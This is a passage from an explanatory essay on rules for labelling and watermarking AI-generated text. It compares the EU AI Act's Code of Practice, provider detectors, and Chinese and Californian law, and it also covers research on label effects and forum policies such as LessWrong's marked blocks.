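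A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small ones. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a local news site with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* stresses that phrase. The Act doesn't tell companies how to meet the requirement. On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a Code of Practice with more detail. Six independent experts drafted it after consulting more than 180 participants. The code has one section for providers and another for deployers, and an organisation can sign either or both.

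Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged it adequate in early July, so signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means and may get more requests for information. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, though Reed Smith says authorities may consider it when setting a fine.

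About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266, with 103 in the provider section and 219 in the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers of open models, are not on the list.

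Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* explains that no single marking technique meets all the Act's requirements, so providers that sign the code must use at least two layers where necessary, such as a watermark and signed metadata. Both layers remain in a report that stays in its original file, but pasting a memo into an email removes the metadata and leaves only the watermark.

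The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, from watermarking. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting, defended this threshold when critics complained that watermarks would spoil AI writing. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, she argued that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the limit with the major providers.

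Many texts that people act on are shorter than this. When Ardley's sales manager asks a chatbot for a fake customer review of 80 words, the provider doesn't have to mark it. If he asks for all fifty reviews at once, the output is long enough to need a watermark, but each review he posts is still too short for a detector to classify reliably. He probably doesn't have to label them either, since a review of hinges is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest. EU consumer law is more useful against this kind of deception than rules about a text's origin, because it bans fake reviews whether a person or a model wrote them.

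According to Reed Smith, the guidelines also exempt from marking translations, source code and text that passes only between machines. A firm's internal system is exempt if it runs in a controlled environment with safeguards against misuse and its output is not meant to leave the firm. Standard editing, such as correcting grammar, is exempt too. A provider may still mark exempt text, as Anthropic does with Claude's translations.

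The Code also requires providers to offer a way to detect their marks. According to Jones Day, this should be available to users, public authorities, researchers and media organisations. It is less clear how well the marks and detectors must work. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet, so companies will at first rely on their own tests. In such tests, each developer found its own watermark at least as good as its rivals'.

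Deployers who sign commit to labels that readers will notice the first time they see a text. They can use a free EU icon, which comes in three versions, or their own equivalent. The label has to show that AI generated or altered the text, but not which facts anyone has checked.

### Which companies mark text?

According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Publishers and providers of newer systems had to comply immediately.

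In mid-August The Next Web described Anthropic as the only company marking text for the new rules. Others followed in the autumn.

| Company | Where it marks text by default | Who can test text for its mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Everywhere, on the models it supports | Eligible organisations |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Gemini | Its public detector doesn't cover text |
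| Mistral | Its assistant, Vibe | Anyone |

UNU emphasises that the Act does not require Anthropic to mark a reply to someone in Singapore. It suspects that one worldwide system is cheaper to build and test than a separate one for Europe. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. The company has since added marks to some models from before August, though its list of supported models still shows gaps for four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

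OpenAI's plan to mark text in the EU covers its coding assistant, Codex, as well as ChatGPT. Rijo adds that the mark is off by default for software companies that build OpenAI's models into their products through its API, but they can switch it on anywhere in the world. Mistral released its marking tools on 2 December, the day the transition period ended. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, the mark is also off by default for developers, but it is always on in Vibe, even when Vibe is running another company's model.

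A company that builds on someone else's model can itself count as a provider and be required to mark AI-generated text, according to Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*. For example, a Dutch start-up that sells a memo-writing tool running on OpenAI's models may have to switch on the mark or add its own.

Google's position is less clear. The Next Web reported in August that Gemini's text had carried a watermark since 2024, but that Google had not yet introduced text marking for the European rules. InfoQ (2026) likewise describes SynthID as part of Gemini's production systems. Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a way to identify content from Google's AI and from its industry partners. According to GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026),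 the detector checks images, video and audio. OpenAI's public checker similarly accepts images and audio but not text.

So what the director can learn from a mark in Joan's memo depends on which chatbot she used. If it was Vibe, he can test the memo on Mistral's public page. If it was Claude, he would need to belong to an organisation that Anthropic admits to its private preview. Anthropic admits regulators, schools, fact-checkers, law enforcement, independent researchers, the media, EU civil society groups, and businesses that must check their own Claude output for compliance. OpenAI considers applications case by case.

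People disagree about whether this is too strict. The Next Web quoted the investor Bill Gurley, who argued in August that if only Anthropic can read its mark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". But opening a detector to everyone has risks too. If a teacher tests thirty human-written essays with a detector that has a 1% false positive rate, there is a 26% chance that it will flag at least one. At the 0.1% rate that Mistral aimed for in its published tests, the chance is about 3%. UNU also worries that the professors, managers and courts who see a result won't have read the page that explains its limits. It cites an experiment in which researchers forged a watermark onto human writing more than 80% of the time, for under $50.

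A public detector seems the better choice if its false positives are rare enough and it shows the error rate beside each result, because the mark doesn't help readers who can't test for it. But Mistral's detector doesn't distinguish a generated document from one that merely contains a generated passage, so it may flag a whole report because of one paragraph.

According to Reed Smith, providers have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across companies, which should spare readers from trying one detector after another to check a text.

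### China and California

China's rules on labelling generated content, which cover text, took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before the European ones. A service that writes text for people must put a visible notice at the beginning of the text, at the end, at a suitable point in the middle, or next to it. It must also add a hidden label to the metadata of any file, with the provider's name and a reference number for the content.

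Chinese and EU rules differ most in what happens after someone posts the text. Chinese platforms must look for the hidden label and tell readers when they find it. If there is no hidden label, the platform must describe the content as possibly generated when the person posting says that AI produced it, and as suspected of being generated when the platform itself finds signs of AI. In the EU, a platform that only hosts other people's content generally isn't a deployer and doesn't have to give readers such a notice under Article 50. Reed Smith reports that the guidelines strongly encourage platforms to help with labelling but don't require it.

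The Chinese rules have no equivalent of the European editorial exception. A user can ask for a copy without the visible notice, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. In almost all cases, the label depends on the text's origin, so Chinese readers should see more labels than European readers, although that may not make them better at spotting false claims. In Lin and Zhang's study, readers in China who saw a very similar notice stopped rating accurate posts as more credible than false ones.

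California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators passed in 2024 and later postponed, took effect on the same day as Article 50. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, calls it "very similar" to the European law, and the two have much in common on images, video and audio. The Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure, give users the option of a visible one, and offer the public a free detection tool. But it doesn't cover text, so if Joan worked in Sacramento, it would give her director a way to check the photograph of a hinge in her memo but not the words.

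### Do news readers gain anything?

Piasecki and colleagues argued in 2024, before the Code and guidelines existed, that the disclosure rule might do too little for news readers. They thought its terms were vague, since almost any subject can become a matter of public interest once enough people share an article about it. Media organisations also have some editorial control over practically everything they publish, so the rule would apply to very little if the exception were read broadly.

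Under a proposed narrower reading, a journalist would have to transform a generated text substantially, not merely paraphrase or fact-check it, before the label could be dropped. If AI only helped with the research, no label would be necessary. In a supporting experiment, 227 Dutch adults saw a headline about either a donation to the national museum or rising immigration, with a note that a journalist or an AI had written the article. Participants wanted to know the source of the news whether or not the subject was controversial.

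Media organisations that sign the Code can rely on their existing review and editorial procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by a model, with no label, once an editor has reviewed it in the usual way. The Next Web contrasts this with text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, which can carry a mark. The comparison is a little misleading, because readers can't see the mark and, as the same article concedes, a light proofread leaves almost nothing to detect.

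The Commission argues that the rules reduce deception. In announcing the Code, it described labels as a way for people to recognise generated content. The Next Web reports that the Commission wants readers to adjust their trust accordingly, with fraud, impersonation and consumer deception as the main dangers. Supporters outside the Commission make the simpler argument that readers should be able to tell whether the words they read reflect a person's thinking.

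Neither argument fully addresses the criticism, because an exempt article has no label for readers to see. A better defence is that an editor's review may help readers more than a label would. If a chatbot's articles are right 80% of the time and the editor judges them as well as Joan judged her memos, about 94% of the articles that pass will be right. Labelling the unreviewed articles would not make them any more reliable. But if the editor approves everything after a quick glance, one article in five will still be wrong, and readers who have learned that unreviewed AI articles carry labels may trust these articles more because they have none.

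The survey of Dutch readers shows that people want to know the source of a text, but not that labels help them make better decisions. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. Publishers therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the label, and Article 50 lets them do so if somebody reviews the text and takes responsibility for it. How much readers gain will depend on whether regulators ask what that review involved.

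## What kind of label would help a reader use a text well?

Suppose half the memos on the director's desk come from a source that is right 95% of the time, and half from a source that is right only 60% of the time. The memos all look alike. As before, acting on a right recommendation gains $100 and acting on a wrong one loses $300. If he acts on every memo, he makes $80 on average from the better source (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300) and loses $60 on the worse one (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300), so he averages $10 a memo overall. If each memo has a label naming its source, he can act on the better source's memos and ignore the rest, and he averages $40 a memo overall.

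The label is worth less if he can check the memos. Suppose a perfect check costs $10 a memo. Without labels he checks everything and averages 0.775 × 100 − 10 = $67.50. With labels he still checks everything and averages the same, because even the better source's errors would cost him an average of $15 a memo if he didn't check.

| Cost of a perfect check | Average without labels | Average with labels | Value of the label |
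|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $67.50 | $67.50 | $0 |
| $25 | $52.50 | $57.50 | $5 |
| $50 | $27.50 | $45 | $17.50 |
| No check possible | $10 | $40 | $30 |

In the middle two rows, he trusts the better source's memos and checks only the worse source's. If he can't check, and he mistakenly trusts the worse source and ignores the better one, he loses $30 a memo, which is $40 worse than having no labels. He could easily make this mistake if the better source was a well-tested model, the worse one was a confident colleague, and he preferred dealing with people.

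A label of origin therefore helps when origin predicts reliability, checking is expensive and the reader interprets the label correctly. "Drafted with AI" can fail to help simply because it doesn't predict reliability. For example, Joan and a colleague might use the same chatbot, but Joan tests the better memos before she forwards them, while her colleague forwards the worse ones unread. All the memos would then have the same "Drafted with AI" label, which would be worth nothing, whereas "Checked by Joan" would be worth the full $30.

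### How it was made, or whether it might mislead

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), an MIT policy brief, argues that anyone designing a label should first decide what it is for. A process label tells people how something was made, while an impact label warns that it may mislead them, whether or not AI was involved. The two aims often conflict, because a generated picture may be harmless art and a genuine video may deceive people if someone cuts out the context. David Rand, who worked on the brief, made the same point to MIT Sloan and added that much misleading content doesn't come from AI.

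The brief gives some good reasons to prefer process labels. How something was made is usually easier to establish than whether it is true, and people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral statement about the method. But viewers don't treat these labels as neutral. In surveys in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China, people said either kind of label would make them less confident that the events shown had happened.

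*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 that compared the labels directly. Each of 7,579 Americans saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "False" and 0.27 for "Manipulated". The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on whether people wanted to share or like the post, while the other labels reduced both.

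In the second experiment, the strongest label combined the two approaches, telling people that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead them. It lowered belief in the claim by 0.34 standard deviations, which means that about 63% of the people who saw no label would have believed the claim more than a typical person who saw this one. The combined effect was no larger than the sum of the two messages' separate effects.

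Every post in these experiments was misleading, so any label that made people more doubtful looked like a success. The experiments can't show how much the labels would reduce belief in true posts. On average, people said the plain "AI-generated" label had helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the content was true, although the label doesn't indicate that.

Impact labels don't have this problem, but somebody has to find out that the content is misleading before applying one. That makes sense on a social network, where a single fact-check can serve millions of people. Joan would have no use for such a label, because she would throw away a memo if she discovered it was wrong.

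### Fisher's case for labelling

In *Something AI Should Tell You* (2024), Fisher argues that social media platforms should make people label AI-generated content, but concedes that the argument from accuracy is weaker for text than for pictures. People mostly use image generators to show things that never happened, whereas companies that put chatbots into search engines and customer service have reasons to make their answers accurate.

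Fisher's better argument for labelling text is that models go wrong in different ways from people. Someone who talks nonsense usually has a motive, such as wanting to impress, and listeners can watch for it. A model that invents a citation has no such motive, so readers need the habit of looking citations up instead. She is "cautiously optimistic" that readers will learn such habits, as they learned to judge other people without understanding how the mind works.

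If she is right, a label could make checking more efficient even when generated text is no less accurate than human text overall. But readers would have to update their checking habits as models change. A reader who learned in 2024 to look for invented citations might now do better to look for real ones that don't support the claim. A label would probably also have to describe where models tend to fail, since general notices seem to do little to prompt these habits.

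Fisher also has reasons that don't depend on accuracy. If bots were promoting the view that Britain should adopt proportional representation, she thinks we could justifiably discount it, because bots don't get a vote. Origin matters directly for this use of text. A council that receives 500 letters in favour of a cycle lane wants to know how many residents want one, and checking the arguments won't reveal that one person's software sent 450 of the letters.

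She makes an exception when someone copies text from ChatGPT and posts it as their own, because she thinks the text then becomes part of that person's expression and needs no label. The council would agree, since a resident who asked a chatbot to write her letter is still one resident. It needs a label that shows whether a person or a bot sent a letter, regardless of whether the words were typed or generated.

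Fisher worries that people may trust labels too much and so believe unlabelled false content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues later found something similar with images. Fisher also recommends reconsidering the case for labelling as evidence emerges on how people respond.

### Credits, sources and signatures

A label could instead credit people and software separately. LeeYouk built a system that does this for images on social media and tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers. Creators record which techniques they used, why, and on which parts of the picture. Viewers can open the record.

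The creators disagreed on what to write. Nine of them described the technique behind the same fully generated picture of an airstrike as simulating a scene, two as extending one and two as enhancing an image. One chose "audio cleanup", which doesn't apply to a still picture. Three attached links to chatbot conversations that belonged to other pictures. Creators took a median of 17 minutes to credit three posts, including waiting time. LeeYouk also warns that someone could gain credibility by admitting to a small edit while hiding that the whole picture was generated.

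The viewers' responses were more encouraging. In 26 of 135 judgements, they were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust that the picture was authentic. They could accept that a creator was being candid without believing what the picture showed. The director would need to read a memo credited as "Claude drafted, Joan edited" in the same way, because he can't tell from the credit whether the hinges are good.

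A record of the source of each claim would be more useful to him. Suppose the price, delivery time and certificate are each 99% likely to be right, the statement about reliability is 80% likely to be right, and the order pays off only if all four are right. Trusting the memo is worth about $10. If he can't tell which claim is weak, checking all four at $10 each is worth about $38. If the memo shows that the first three came from Ardley's documents and the statement about reliability has no source, he can check only that statement, which is worth about $60.

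This record works just as well for a memo that Joan typed herself, because it concerns the evidence and not who chose the words. It has to include the evidence itself, though, because most people in the experiment with the assistant Theta never opened a link, and a link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Printing the brochure passage under the sentence it supports would save the director from having to look for it.

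Another proposal is to have a named person vouch for the text. During an argument about LessWrong's rules, one author suggested a statement beginning "I stand by the content of this piece". Anyone can write that without checking the text, so it is informative only if people who haven't checked are afraid to make it. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and checking costs Joan $10 of her time, she gains by checking only if the penalty for vouching for a wrong memo is more than $50. If only half the errors come to light, the penalty has to exceed $100. If the chatbot improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $500, or $1,000 if half the errors go unnoticed. So vouching for a chatbot's work without reading it becomes more tempting as chatbots improve.

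A specific statement is harder to fake because it can be checked. If Joan says she contacted the body that issued Ardley's certificate on Tuesday, that body can confirm whether she did. Her memo might end like this: "A chatbot drafted this from three brochures. I have the price in writing and have confirmed the certificate. I haven't checked reliability." The director then knows which claim to check and whom to ask about the others. Most labelling rules would require only the first sentence of that note, and he could do almost as well without it.

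Finally, people could certify that they wrote a text themselves. One LessWrong reader preferred marking the human sections of a post to marking the generated ones, because it felt more like an option than a punishment. Marking human writing would also take less work if most writing comes to involve AI. But participants in LeeYouk's early interviews worried that the "human-written" category was ambiguous and that people would claim it strategically.

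Nobody can confirm from the words alone that a certificate of human authorship is true. Suppose people wrote 50 of 100 memos and a chatbot wrote the rest. If all 50 human writers certify their memos and 10 people falsely certify generated ones, one certificate in six is false. If only half of the human writers certify theirs, two in seven are false. Even from a true certificate, the director couldn't learn whether the writer knew anything about hinges, although someone reading a love letter might care a great deal that a person wrote it.

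### LessWrong's marked blocks

In March 2025 LessWrong required established authors who used AI to vouch for everything in the resulting text. They had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that the style requirement had amounted to a ban on generated text. They had enforced this ban fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

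In March 2026 LessWrong replaced this with a rule about who wrote the words. Authors must put "LLM output" in a marked block with the model's name at the top. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover code, light editing, or a person's own account of facts and arguments that a model helped find. Software scans each post for generated text outside the blocks and automatically rejects any post that scores above a threshold. Established authors used to be exempt from automatic rejection, and the moderators planned to lower the threshold.

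The announcement draws on TsviBT's essay about testimony but doesn't require readers to agree that models lack minds. It is enough that the named author didn't write the words. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author may reread the sentence and realise they aren't confident about it.

The block shows readers who want the author's own testimony what to discount. It is less useful to readers who only want accurate facts, because an author could get every fact from a chatbot, check none of them, write them up by hand and need no block. One reader cared more about this problem than about who chose the words, and proposed flagging unverified facts that came from a model. Another replied that relying on such facts was ordinary bad research, like careless use of Google.

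The moderators had featured a post about solar storms whose author had used a model for research. An expert who saw it later judged its plasma physics "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the post then conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have liked, but he still thought most complaints about the use of a model missed the point.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda objected that the rule "lumps in many kinds of LLM assistance". He often dictates a full draft, has Gemini tidy it in his own style, and then edits the result. By his reading, the rule would have required him to mark several of his popular posts in a format that suggested readers should ignore them. He would have preferred a tag with a range of options for how much a model had contributed.

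The moderator Oliver Habryka replied that a tag saying "50% AI written" would defeat the purpose. Posts on the site often contain remarks such as "I was surprised by X", and a reader of a mixed post couldn't tell which surprises the author had felt and which the model had invented. But he said that dictation with light editing was fine, and so was using a model's suggestions about structure. He put the limit somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Another moderator reported that Nanda's posts had all scored zero on the site's detector. Nanda was satisfied, but suggested that the rule say "written or dictated".

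So the moderators were applying a more lenient rule than the one they had published. A footnote to the announcement on what counts as substantial editing reads "We'll know it when we see it". That may be reasonable on a small forum whose moderators answer questions, but a new author can't tell from it which edits will count as substantial.

Other readers complained that the rule relies on authors to report themselves. An author has to know the policy, understand the reasons for it and admit to something that many readers look down on. The detector exists because Habryka didn't trust authors' own judgement much either. Asked why people couldn't vouch for their posts, he said that they, including many with high standing on the site, were surprisingly bad at telling whether an edited text still said what they meant. He also offered to let authors ask the moderators before publication whether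 they could leave out the blocks.

The blocks were also hard to see. Generated text appeared in a slightly different typeface, between an opening and a closing mark, and several readers thought that only the first paragraph of the demonstration was generated. One nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule. Habryka said the subtlety was deliberate, because authors would avoid a block that looked like a warning. He wanted curious readers to be able to find out where a passage came from, without constantly reminding everybody else. This is a dilemma for any label that writers apply themselves, since fewer writers will use a label that puts readers off. But the design works only if readers know when to be curious, and they often don't know.

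### Three other rules

The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked authors who used AI for their writing to disclose this at the top of their posts, but later dropped the policy. Some who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclosures. Others posted low-effort generated text with a note claiming that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The disclosures were therefore sometimes least reliable on the posts where readers most needed them, as Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) had predicted of voluntary labels.

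Since July 2026 the forum has run every post through the detector Pangram. Posts are labeled "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or get no label. Some posts with a little generated text go unlabeled because the boundaries are loose. Authors can see the label while drafting and can appeal to the moderators, who say Pangram has been remarkably accurate. But the moderators had been using Pangram to decide who needed to disclose AI use, so their impression is not an independent test.

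Like LessWrong's rule, this automatic label is incomplete because it covers only the wording. During a discussion of the earlier disclosure rule, one commenter objected to basing it on who drafted the words, because that would miss an author who repeated a model's mistaken research in their own words but catch one who had worked through many careful drafts with a model. Another commenter disagreed because he used the forum differently. He said he came half for good ideas and half to hear from the person whose name was on the post.

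The automatic label may work well, though, for deciding which posts to open. The moderators say that posts written entirely by AI are, for now, overwhelmingly likely to be low-quality or off-topic. A reader can't tell whether a post is good without spending time on it, and the label is easy to understand. So the conditions that made labels valuable on the director's desk roughly hold here too. They would no longer hold if generated posts became as good as the rest and readers kept skipping them.

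In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes that people post raw AI output only as a sample of what a model produces. Otherwise they must improve it first, which includes making sure that its references exist and support the text. Gwern reasons that readers gain nothing from a pasted chatbot answer because they can ask a chatbot themselves, and that an author should never spend much less effort on a comment than its readers will. If 100 people each take four minutes to read a comment, they spend nearly seven hours on it, so an hour of the author's time is well spent. The rule would help readers whatever they wanted from the text, but they can't see whether the author has followed it.

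Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, makes it a rule to write anything that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I" himself. He lets a model proofread his posts and write the documentation for his software, but he removes sentences such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model has made up the reason. This division suits how readers use each kind of text. They can check that a command deletes a file by trying it on one they don't need, but they have to take Willison's word for why he designed the command that way.
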